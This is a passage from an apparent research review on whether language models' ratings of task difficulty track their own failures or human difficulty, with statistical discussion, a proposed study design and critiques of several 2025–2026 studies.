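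Spearman correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

| Share of tasks failed | Spearman when AUROC is 0.56 | Spearman when AUROC is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

When a model fails 10% of tasks, the Spearman correlation between its ratings and its outcomes is only 0.52 even if it rates every failed task above every solved one. This is because the ratings put the tasks in a full order, while the outcomes only divide them into two groups. A correlation of 0.30 can therefore be better evidence than it looks. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79 at a 10% failure rate and 0.67 at a 50% failure rate.

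Tied ratings change the conversion between AUROC and Spearman correlation. If a model gives 80% of tasks one rating and the other 20% a higher one, the correlation is about 1.44 times as large as it would be without ties at the same AUROC. Such ties are likely when a model uses only a few points on a ten-point scale.

Walz and colleagues propose a measure that equals the AUROC when outcomes are either solved or failed, and (Spearman + 1)/2 when ratings and outcomes are both continuous. An AUROC of 0.70 for the model's failures and a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with a continuous measure of human difficulty would both score 0.70. The measure puts both results on one scale but does not remove the noise from testing each task only once.

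### Design faults that mislead

Showing the rater the answer may change which reference the rating follows. Someone who already knows that the answer to a Dutch word puzzle is *advocaat* may underestimate how hard the puzzle is. A model that sees the answer also has less evidence that it could not have found the answer itself, so its rating may depend more on the topic or wording than on its own ability.

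A model that rates a task after solving it can use the length of its attempt or the number of dead ends, which anyone reading the attempt could also see. Song and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature (a setting that controls how random their word choices are) was high or low. After writing a deliberately crazy sentence, the models nearly always said "high", whatever the actual setting. A study that collects ratings after solving should also have another model rate the task from the same written attempt.

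Suppose a model fails half its tasks 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and its ratings separate the two groups perfectly. If a study runs each task only once, the expected AUROC is only about 0.70, because the model will solve some of the harder tasks and fail some of the easier ones by chance. Blandfort and Pawar deal with this by estimating a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could be expected to reach with the available data.

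The AUROC is unreliable when the model solves almost every task. If the model solves 98 of 100 tasks, the AUROC depends entirely on how the two failed tasks rank against the solved ones. Moving one failed task from the top of the difficulty ranking to the bottom would reduce a perfect AUROC to 0.5.

**Pooling unlike tasks or models can distort the results.** Combining types of puzzle can reverse a correlation, as happened with arithmetic and mazes, and combining models can create one. Suppose a weak model rates every task 7 and fails 60% of them, and a strong model rates every task 3 and fails 10%. Neither model's ratings separate hard tasks from easy ones, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling their results gives 0.77, because the weaker model has higher ratings and more failures.

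**The human labels may come from a different population than the one the ratings describe.** A model's ratings might reflect difficulty for an ordinary adult when the labels come from olympiad contestants. The ratings could then correlate weakly with the labels even though they follow human difficulty. Similarly, questions about French popular culture would probably rank differently in difficulty for people who grew up in Japan than for people who grew up in France. Labels assigned by experts add another uncertainty, since they are judgments about what people will find hard rather than records of how people performed.

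### A minimal design

A study could avoid most of these problems with one target model, two other models of similar ability and about 200 tasks:

1. Choose four or five types of task that the target model sometimes fails, with discordant items in both directions within each type. Include tasks on which the three models' results differ.
2. Have at least 30 people from a stated group attempt each task.
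3. Fix the tools, reasoning budget and success rule, and state them in the rating prompt.
4. Collect ratings in fresh conversations before any attempts, without showing the answer. Ask how hard the task is for the model itself, for the group of people tested, for AI models in general, and with nobody specified. Have the other two models rate how hard each task is for the target as well.
5. Run 30 new attempts per task with each model, apart from any attempts used to select the tasks. Use the variation between attempts to estimate the reliability of the failure rates.
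6. Calculate the results within each type of task before combining them. Control for human difficulty, other models' failures, and the length and vocabulary of the question, and repeat the analysis for a range of reliabilities.

This would take 18,000 model attempts and 6,000 human answers. With 200 tasks, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.20, ignoring the extra uncertainty added by correcting for noise. To have the same chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.12, as in the corrected example, it would need about 540 tasks.

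The target model's "for you" ratings would count as self-referential if, after all these controls, they still predicted its failures and did so better than its ratings for AI in general. There would be evidence of privileged access if the target also predicted its own failures better than the other two models predicted them, after allowing for each model's general ability to judge tasks. The ratings would count as human-referenced if they remained linked only to human difficulty, and as generic-AI ratings if they remained linked only to other models' failures. If none of these links remained after controlling for length and vocabulary, the ratings might reflect little more than the wording of the questions.

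## When models rate exam questions for students, whose difficulty do they report?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used a design close to this one. They collected difficulty ratings from 21 models, tested the same models on the same questions, and compared both with real students' results. They wanted to know whether a model could judge a new question's difficulty from its text, which would save test developers the usual step of trying it out on large numbers of students.

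The questions came from four exams:

| Exam | Questions | Measure of student difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE (the US medical licensing exam) | 667 | Share of correct answers, rescaled, from over 300 medical students per question |
| Cambridge English reading tests | 793 | IRT difficulty |
| SAT (a US college admission test), reading and writing | 1,338 | Easy, medium or hard |
| SAT, mathematics | 1,385 | Easy, medium or hard |

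Each model had two roles. As an observer, it received a question with the correct answer and rated the question's difficulty, as a teacher or test developer would. As an actor, it answered the question without seeing the solution, and Li and colleagues marked it right or wrong. They designed the observer task as a judgment about difficulty for students and never asked a model how hard a question was for the model itself.

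### A weak link to the models' own errors

The ratings agreed only weakly with the questions' difficulty for students. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.28 across models and exams, with GPT-4.1 the highest at 0.44 and GPT-5 at 0.34. The ratings also predicted the models' own errors only weakly. The AUROC averaged 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness" and conclude that models fail to predict their own limitations.

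That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because if students and models fail different questions, a good rating of student difficulty should only weakly predict the model's errors. To measure this difference, Li and colleagues fitted a one-parameter IRT model to the 21 models' answers, which gave each question a pooled difficulty for models. On the USMLE, this correlated with student difficulty at only 0.134. If a model ranked the USMLE questions perfectly by student difficulty, its ratings would therefore predict its own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.57, and it would look almost as "blind" as the models in the study.

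By the same reasoning, if the actual ratings followed only student difficulty, their correlation with model failures would be roughly the product of the first two columns below. Adding 1 to this product and halving the sum puts it on the AUROC scale.

| Exam | Ratings and student difficulty | Pooled model difficulty and student difficulty | AUROC expected if ratings followed only student difficulty | AUROC found |
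|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.134 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Cambridge | 0.30 | 0.309 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SAT reading | 0.29 | 0.304 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.386 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The expected values are close to those Li and colleagues found. They are approximate because they use the failures of all 21 models in place of each model's own. The match also doesn't prove that the ratings are human-referenced, since ratings that followed the wording of the questions could be just as weakly linked to errors. But an average AUROC of 0.56 is about what human-referenced ratings would produce, so it gives little evidence about what the models could report if asked about themselves.

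GPT-5 is an exception. The same estimate gives it an expected AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56, but it scored 0.73 on the Cambridge questions and 0.72 on SAT reading. Although it made only about 30 errors on each, which puts the standard error around 0.05, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. GPT-5's errors may follow student difficulty more closely than the pooled failures do, but that could explain a score of 0.73 only if its errors fell almost exactly on the questions students found hardest.

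GPT-5's ratings for students therefore probably contain some information about what GPT-5, or AI models in general, get wrong. One possible reason is that GPT-5 rates a question as tricky when the answer key differs from the option it would have chosen. Testing whether the information is specific to GPT-5 would require controlling for student difficulty and other models' errors, which Li and colleagues did not do.

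### Do the models share a standard of their own?

Li and colleagues found that the models' ratings generally agreed more with one another than with student difficulty, a pattern they call a "machine consensus". Independent errors could not produce this pattern. On SAT reading, ratings from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, correlated with student difficulty at 0.49 and 0.50. If each set of ratings were student difficulty plus unrelated errors, the correlation between the two sets would be only about 0.25. Any stronger agreement must come from something else the models share.

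The shared part could be a general idea of which questions AI models fail, which would make the ratings generic-AI ratings. It could also be a reliance on question length and vocabulary, or the same secondhand beliefs about what students find hard. Correlating the ratings with the pooled model difficulty would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues report only how each relates to student difficulty.

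On SAT mathematics, the best single model's ratings correlated with student difficulty at 0.56, and averaging the ratings of the best 14 models raised the correlation to 0.66. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models and keeps what their ratings share, so the shared part must partly reflect how hard the questions are for students. The gain is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the student results to choose which models to combine. On the USMLE, adding weaker models lowered the correlation immediately.

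The paper also concludes that the models' actual failures match student difficulty even less well than their ratings do. This is true of the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings correlated with student difficulty at 0.49 on the Cambridge questions, compared with 0.309 for the pooled failures. For the average rater, the two correlations are nearly equal on every exam (see the table), and the pooled failures are very slightly ahead on three of the four. Depending on the exam, the ratings of 8 to 15 of the 21 models beat the pooled failures.

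The better raters match student difficulty more closely than the pooled AI difficulty does, which is evidence against generic-AI ratings. A rating based only on which questions AI models fail would normally match student difficulty no better than the failures themselves do, so the better raters must be using something closer to student difficulty. However, at most two of the 21 models were wrong on 75.6% of the USMLE questions, so the pooled difficulty barely distinguishes most of the questions. A finer measure of AI difficulty might come closer to student difficulty.

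The answers also show that the discordant items in these exams are mostly questions that students find hard and models solve. Of the USMLE questions in the third that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. For the easier two thirds, the figure works out to about 78%, so student difficulty made little difference to whether nearly all models succeeded. On the other exams, over 90% of the models solved between 22% and 32% of the hardest third. On every exam, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for students were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. The four exams therefore can't show whether a model would give a high difficulty rating to a question that students find easy but the model itself fails.

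### Does a model's own ease lower its ratings?

A rating meant for students can also be too low because the question is easy for the model. In people, this is called the curse of knowledge, where someone who knows a subject well has trouble imagining not knowing it. Li and colleagues found that ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, especially those from advanced models, and attribute this to the models' ability.

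Their main evidence comes from role-play. They told each model that it was a weak, average or good student taking the exam, then had it answer the questions. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT mathematics questions right without a role and 91.4% when told it was a weak student.

This shows that the models did not make a weak student's mistakes on request, but it does not show whose difficulty their ratings describe. A mathematics teacher who could not convincingly fail a school exam may still know which questions the class will get wrong. Role-play can also work better with a different setup. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play whole classrooms of students and compared the results with those of real pupils on US national tests. It reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with real difficulty, with better predictions from the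 mathematically weaker models. That fits the idea that a model's own ability interferes with imitating students' answers.

More capable models do not generally seem to give worse ratings. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better raters, but in all five of their pairs from the same series, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, the larger model had the higher average correlation with student difficulty. GPT-5 had a lower correlation than GPT-4.1 on three exams, but on the USMLE it had the highest of all 21 models, at 0.36.

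### Low labels in the right order

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of ratings that are too low. Models were shown questions from a US college admission test of reading and writing, with the correct answers and explanations, and labeled each question easy, medium or hard. The table shows how they labeled the 65 hard questions among the 217 in the test set, and the correlation across all 217.

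| Model | Labelled easy | Labelled medium | Labelled hard | Spearman correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 34 | 28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 25 | 3 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 almost never used the label "hard", but their labels still carried information about how difficult the questions were for students. GPT-5 called 181 of the 217 questions easy and the other 36 medium. Of those 36, 28 were hard for students, 8 were medium and none were easy.

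In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading questions correctly. At that rate it would fail about five of these 217 questions, far fewer than the 36 it labelled medium, so its labels do not simply describe its own failures. Their order reflects student difficulty to some extent, even if their low overall level comes from GPT-5's own ability.

The low level may not even be a mistake. The prompt asked for the difficulty of the question without naming any group of people, and most of these questions are easy for GPT-5 and for a very good student. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model played a student, using 1,338 questions. This part probably overlaps with the earlier study, since the two share several authors and the number of questions and GPT-5's correlation without a role are the same. It gives a closer look at how the labels change with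 the student described:

| Role given to GPT-5 | Score for finding hard questions (F1) | Spearman correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.38 |
| Good student | 0.000 | 0.35 |
| Average student | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| Weak student | 0.318 | 0.50 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the hard questions the model finds with how often its "hard" labels are right. GPT-5 scored almost the same without a role as it did when playing a good student, including on easy and medium questions. When no student is specified, its labels seem to describe something close to difficulty for a strong test-taker, which could be a strong student or GPT-5 itself. Describing a weaker student changed both how hard it rated the questions overall and how it ranked them, so it can at least partly adjust whose difficulty it rates.

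Playing a student did not improve every model's ranking of the questions by difficulty. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.49 without a role and 0.47 as a weak student, although it identified many more of the hard questions in that role. Li and colleagues found that averaging a model's ratings across the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to averaging out noise. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5 on the reading questions, because the average-student and weak-student roles each improved its correlation on their own.

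GPT-5 also labeled questions as easier when it reasoned more. Its F1 for hard questions fell from 0.308 at the minimal reasoning setting to zero at the medium setting. One explanation is that working through a question makes it look easy to the model, which then affects the label. But more reasoning could also lead the model to rely more on the explanation it was given, which can make any answer look obvious.

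### When the prompt specifies the students

Two medical studies from October 2026 specify whose difficulty is meant. The prompt in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) named the examinees and defined the scale. A rating of 0 meant the question that the most examinees got right, and 100 meant the one that the fewest got right, with the other questions spread evenly in between. Correct ratings would therefore average about 50. The questions came from the USMLE and from the PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants, and the models again saw the answers.

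| Model | USMLE: average rating | USMLE: correlation with examinee difficulty | PANCE: average rating | PANCE: correlation with examinee difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 | 0.39 | 30 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 0.39 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 0.16 | 47 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 0.13 | 40 | 0.32 |

The strongest models rated the questions as much too easy but ranked their difficulty most accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol never rated a PANCE question above 58. Gemma 3, an older and smaller open model from Google, gave an average rating close to 50 but ranked the questions only slightly better than chance. The rankings suggest we shouldn't conclude from the level of the ratings alone that the strong models report their own difficulty and Gemma 3 reports the examinees'.

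*The “Easy Trap”* (La Hadi, Alibasa et al., 2026) describes a similar combination in arithmetic. Ratings from four AI systems correlated at 0.52 to 0.70 with the results of 770 Indonesian undergraduates, but the systems underestimated the difficulty of questions that are hard because of common misconceptions. A model that does not share a misconception may fail to identify the questions that trigger it.

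Claude Opus 5 diagnosed its own errors similarly. Xiong and colleagues gave it pairs of questions it had already compared, along with the real examinee results, and had it write guidance for future comparisons. The USMLE guidance warns against treating "your own instant recognition of the disease" as evidence that examinees found a question easy, and the PANCE guidance warns against lowering a rating because a fact "feels elementary to you".

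These warnings fit the curse of knowledge, but they are a model's interpretation of its past reasoning, not a measurement of what caused the errors. When seven open models received the guidance, their accuracy in choosing the harder of two questions rose in some cases and fell in others. If the errors came mainly from how easy the model itself found the questions, and a warning could correct for that, accuracy should have improved more consistently.

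The level and order of ratings can also change separately. Claude Opus 5 wrote another guide, for rating single questions, that described typical questions in each fifth of the difficulty scale. With this guide, its average USMLE rating rose from 25 to 39, much closer to the correct level, while the correlation between its ratings and examinee difficulty stayed at 0.44. Its low ratings without the guide may therefore come partly from how it uses the scale. Models may also have learned from textbooks and exam guides to overestimate medical students, which would lower their ratings even if they weren't judging difficulty by their own ability.

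To separate these explanations, a researcher could take questions that examinees find equally hard and check whether a model rates the ones it gets wrong as harder. It should if its own ease affects the ratings, but not if it only overestimates students in general.

### The same models as judges and examinees

The other medical study comes closer to this test. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), six open models rated how difficult questions would be for examinees and also answered the questions themselves. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and what probability the model gave to the correct option. The probability is more informative than a right or wrong answer because it shows how close the model came to being wrong.

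For each model, the table compares how well its ratings and its own difficulty with the questions correlate with examinee difficulty. The model's own difficulty is measured by how little probability it gave to the correct option.

| Model | USMLE: ratings | USMLE: own difficulty | PANCE: ratings | PANCE: own difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
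| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Gemma 4's ratings matched how hard the questions were for examinees better than its own difficulty with the questions did. Ratings that reflected only its own difficulty would normally match less well, so they must contain other information about examinees. GPT-OSS showed a larger gap in the same direction, but it reasoned before answering. That probably pushed most of its option probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would make them a poor measure of how hard it found a question.

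MedGemma and Gemma 3 show the opposite pattern. The questions that were hard for them tended to be hard for examinees too, but their ratings mostly did not reflect this. If the models had reported how hard each question was for them, their ratings would have correlated with examinee difficulty about twice as strongly or more. Their ratings were therefore poor estimates of examinee difficulty, and apparently did not report the models' own difficulty either.

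Memorised difficulty data could explain some of the agreement on the USMLE, because those questions and their difficulty values are public. This explanation is less likely for the PANCE, because its difficulty values are not public and Gemma 4's ratings did even better on it. Xiong and colleagues did not correlate each model's ratings directly with its own answers, so even Gemma 4's ratings could still depend, to a smaller degree, on how hard the model itself finds the questions.

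## Do a model's ratings track its own failures?

The exam studies asked how hard questions were for students, so they reveal little about what models can report about themselves. Three other studies asked about the task in general or about the model, and compared the ratings with the same model's results. Their questions differed in whose difficulty they asked about, and in whether the model had already tried the task:

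| Study | When the model gave its rating | Whose difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Wrong and More Confident* | Before answering, in a separate conversation | Nobody's in particular: models rated problems "for difficulty" |
| *The Self-Execution Benchmark* | Before answering, in a separate session | The model's: which questions would be "easier for itself" |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, main experiment | After answering, in the same reply | The model's: "how much effort did you expend" |
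| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, second experiment | Before answering, in the same reply | The model's: "how much effort will you need to expend" |

The first two papers describe their rating prompts without printing them, so the quoted words come from those descriptions. None of the three studies compares the ratings with people's results on the same tasks, so they can show whether the ratings track a model's own failures, but not whether the ratings track human difficulty more closely.

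### Rating economics problems in advance

The economics experiment, *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each model attempted the original version of every problem ten times and was asked to explain its answer in five of those attempts. The best model got 83.4% right and the worst 27.4%.

Accuracy tended to be lower when difficulty ratings were higher, as expected, but the correlation was weak (−0.185). The table divides the 2,157 ratings into four groups.

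| Difficulty rating | Number of ratings | Correct answers | Problems the model failed on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 565 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 617 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 604 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 371 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models did about equally well in the two easiest groups, so a rating of 3 predicted roughly the same accuracy as a rating of 6. Accuracy fell sharply only for ratings above 7.5. In about 80 cases, a model rated a problem 4 or below and then got it wrong on all ten attempts. Treating the four groups as a four-point scale gives an AUROC of about 0.60, not much better than the average of 0.56 for the models' ratings of exam difficulty for students.

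Noise in the accuracy figures explains little of the weak correlation. With ten attempts per problem, their reliability should be about 0.83 or higher, and correcting for it would only strengthen the correlation to about −0.20. Pooling the models may weaken the correlation more, because some models may give higher ratings than others overall, adding variation unrelated to the problems. Each model's ratings could therefore track its own failures more closely than the pooled correlation suggests.

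Across models, average difficulty rating had almost no relationship with accuracy (Spearman correlation −0.07). All the models rated the same problems, so the weaker ones should have given higher ratings on average if they were describing their own difficulty. Price per call was a much better guide to a model's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76.

Models would produce this flat pattern if they rated difficulty for humans or for AI in general, because neither depends on which model is rating. Self-referential ratings could also produce it if each model gave its top ratings to whatever it found hardest, regardless of how often it failed. Distinguishing human-referenced from generic-AI ratings would have required results from graduate students. The problems are based on qualifying exams, so such results may exist for the original questions.

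### Raising the failure rate without changing the answer

The experiment also tested the models on a second version of each problem, which added an irrelevant passage that looked useful but didn't change the correct answer or the method of reaching it. The passages had a median length of 37 words. They reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them.

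Self-referential ratings fell by 0.18 points when accuracy dropped by 12 percentage points. They should have risen, by about 1.1 points if the ratings ran evenly from 1 for a problem the model never fails to 10 for one it always fails. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to +0.02, so a rise anywhere near 1.1 points is very unlikely.

This is better evidence than the weak correlation because it compares two versions of the same problem, and the experimenter controlled the difference between them. It also counts against two other explanations of the ratings. If the models had rated problems by length, the extra words would have raised the ratings. If they had rated difficulty for AI systems in general, the ratings should also have risen, provided the models had learned that irrelevant text distracts AI systems, which researchers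 had documented by 2023. It is unclear whether human-referenced ratings should have risen, because nobody measured whether the passages would distract economics students.

The result shows that the models did not predict how the passage would affect their own answers. The paper interprets this as models failing to notice that they have been misled, but the rating prompt told them not to solve the problem, so they might not have been misled yet.

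Adding the passage reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy in their original form. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the easiest group and 6.1 points in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it already fails every time, and such problems were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. Among problems that a model originally solved at least half the time, the trend was only half as strong and no longer statistically significant. With the passage added, accuracy from the easiest group to the hardest was 49.0%, 53.4%, 49.1% and 32.0%, so the original ratings still separated only the hardest group from the rest.

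### Sorting questions by difficulty for the model itself

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* asked 15 models to sort questions, in groups of four, from easiest to hardest for the model itself. The 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a common multiple-choice test, and covered ten subjects, including abstract algebra, geography and business ethics. In separate sessions, the models answered the questions one at a time.

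To calculate the true order, the researchers first put every question the model answered correctly ahead of every question it got wrong. They then ordered the questions within each set by the number of tokens in the model's answers. Suppose a model answers question A correctly in 100 tokens and B correctly in 300, but gets C wrong in 150. The true order from easiest to hardest is A, B, C, even though B took the most tokens. The score is the share of pairs of questions that the model put in the right order, so guessing would give 50%.

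Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. GPT-4.1 scored 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% and OpenAI's o4-mini 67%. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at sorting than comparable models that don't, averaging 68.3% and 68.7% respectively. They did answer more of the questions correctly (88.2% compared with 80.1%).

A score of 70% does not show that a model can predict its own errors, because most of the score could come from predicting the length of its answers. If a model answers 88.2% of questions correctly, only about 21% of random pairs will contain one right answer and one wrong one. Token counts decide the order of the other 79%. A model could therefore score 70% by ordering three quarters of those pairs correctly and guessing on the mixed pairs.

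Predicting length doesn't necessarily require self-knowledge either. Anyone who has seen a chatbot answer questions knows that algebra takes longer answers than geography. A simple rule could rate abstract algebra, physics, formal logic and high-school mathematics as harder than the other six subjects. If the groups mix subjects at random, 48% of pairs will contain one question of each kind. If the rule is right for 90% of those pairs and guesses at random on the other 52%, it scores 69%. The 90% is an assumption, but the example shows that knowledge about subjects could produce scores like those of the larger models.

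The gap between larger and smaller models is also hard to interpret because invalid rankings counted as wrong, and smaller models more often failed to follow the required format. Larger models may also know more about which subjects need long answers. It is also unclear whether the models, which received the questions "along with their respective answers", saw the multiple-choice options or the correct answers. Seeing the correct answers could change how hard the questions looked.

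A simple check would be to compare each model's rankings with the other models' results. If GPT-4.1's rankings matched Gemini's results as closely as GPT-4.1's own, they would describe what is hard for models in general. Separate scores for errors and token counts would also help, as would a comparison with how often people get the questions wrong.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's question was about the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about which of several "berries" is not botanically a true berry.

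Many people would get the last two questions wrong, which suggests that the models were relying partly on what is difficult for people. Claude's explanation, that the question required recalling a very precise number, would apply to people too. Gemini's explanation was about AI, namely that its training data would mislead it because people use the word "berry" loosely. The task was also awkward because a model that can supply the correct answer can usually answer the question. A model could avoid this problem by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors of the product, which it would already have as the answer, but none of the models proposed anything similar.

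### Effort and ability ratings after the task

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked about difficulty less directly. After answering a question, each model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its effort, its ability to solve the task, its confidence and how pleasant the task was. They chose to ask how much effort the model had put in because they considered the effort a task requires a measure of its objective difficulty.

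Effort was narrowly the best single predictor of failure overall. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 across 17 overlapping task categories, compared with 0.66 for confidence. Effort did better than confidence on procedural tasks such as debugging code (0.77 against 0.68) and much worse on factual recall (0.68 against 0.83). This makes sense because failing to remember a fact needn't take more effort than remembering it.

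Effort ratings may also have an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because fewer of them cluster at one end of the scale. Models gave the maximum confidence of 10 in 37.3% of cases, so confidence ratings could not separate those questions, while only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the easy end of the scale. Effort ratings had a correlation of at most 0.14 with response length, so they did not simply reflect how much the model had written.

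Much of the ratings' predictive power seems to come from separating hard tasks from easy ones. On average, the models got 94% of questions right on a task about recognising people's intentions, and 4% on one about the pronunciation of Japanese characters. If a model gives high effort ratings to all the Japanese questions and low ones to all the intention questions, its ratings will predict its failures well across the two tasks, even if they don't separate the characters it can read from those it can't. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the best single rating had an average AUROC of 0.75 when the analysis combined questions from different tasks. Within single tasks, the average was about 0.65 to 0.68, even though that analysis used whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model and task.

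Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 between size and effort on the easier set and −0.25 on the harder one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the ratings therefore reflect the model as well as the task. The economics ratings showed no such pattern. One possible reason is that "how much effort did you expend" asks a model about its own work, while a request to rate difficulty does not. But there were only 12 models, several from the same families, so differences in how they use the scale could also be responsible.

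The models also ranked the tasks by effort in nearly the same order. Their agreement is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.81 between two models, compared with 0.53 for confidence. We would expect some agreement if the ratings were self-referential, because models tend to fail the same tasks. But a shared idea of which tasks are hard would produce it too, so we can't tell from this agreement whether each model's ratings are about itself or about AI in general.

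### Effort and ability ratings before the task

A rating made after a task can draw on the attempt. In the second experiment, which used only the harder set, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six of the models to rate each question before answering it or declining to answer.

The test sorts each model's questions from most to least promising, according to the model's ratings. It then calculates the model's accuracy on the top part of the list for every possible cut-off and averages the results. This average is high if the model tends to solve the questions it rates as promising. A random order would give roughly the model's overall accuracy.

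The table shows the scores for three of the models. It also includes a calculated score for sorting the questions only by task, with the model's best of the nine tasks first and the questions within each task in random order.

| Model | Random order | Sorted by task only | Confidence | Effort | Ability | All three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
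| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

All the ratings did far better than a random order. But for GPT-5.2 mini and DeepSeek, no single rating did better than sorting by task, and combining all three did only slightly better. Most of these two models' scores could come from detecting that a question belongs to a very hard exam, without any information specific to that question. Claude's ratings did better than sorting by task, so they probably contain some information about individual questions, though it could be about what is hard for any model rather than for Claude in particular.

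Effort ratings lost their advantage when models gave them in advance. Confidence was the best single predictor for four of the six models, while effort was best for the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The earlier advantage may therefore come partly from information in the models' own attempts.

The model may also have solved some questions before rating them, since it wrote its rating and answer in the same reply and could have reasoned before replying. The economics experiment collected ratings in separate conversations and told the model not to solve the problem, but a reasoning model could still have ignored that instruction.

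### Do a model's own ratings add anything to an outsider's?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran an analysis that comes close to directly testing whose difficulty the ratings reflect. They had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of their 12 models, rate every question in two separate runs, once for its difficulty for "a typical LLM" and once for "a typical college-graduated human being". They then tested whether the 12 models' own ratings, given after the task, improved predictions of each model's failures when Opus's ratings were already included.

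For each model, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from several quantities at once:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bD + cR))

Here D is Opus's difficulty rating and R is the model's own rating of something such as effort. The values of a, b and c are those that best fit the results. If c is zero, the model's own rating adds nothing to Opus's. A second version of the equation includes both of Opus's ratings.

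The table shows how much adding a model's own rating improved the fit, averaged over the 12 models. The measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², is 0 for a prediction based only on the overall success rate and 1 for a perfect prediction. A total of 0.2 already counts as a very good fit. The rows for length come from a separate analysis that used prompt and response length instead of Opus's ratings.

| Already in the prediction | Effort adds | Ability adds | Confidence adds |
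|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier set** | | | |
| Length of prompt and response | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Opus's rating for a person | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Opus's rating for an LLM | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Both of Opus's ratings | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| **Harder set** | | | |
| Length of prompt and response | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Opus's rating for a person | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Opus's rating for an LLM | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
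| Both of Opus's ratings | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The models' own ratings added some information beyond Opus's. On the easier set, effort, ability and confidence were each statistically significant for most of the 12 models, whichever of Opus's ratings the prediction included. On the harder set, only ability was significant for most models with either Opus rating. Effort was significant for six of the 12 when the prediction included Opus's rating for a person, and confidence was significant for six when it included Opus's rating for an LLM.

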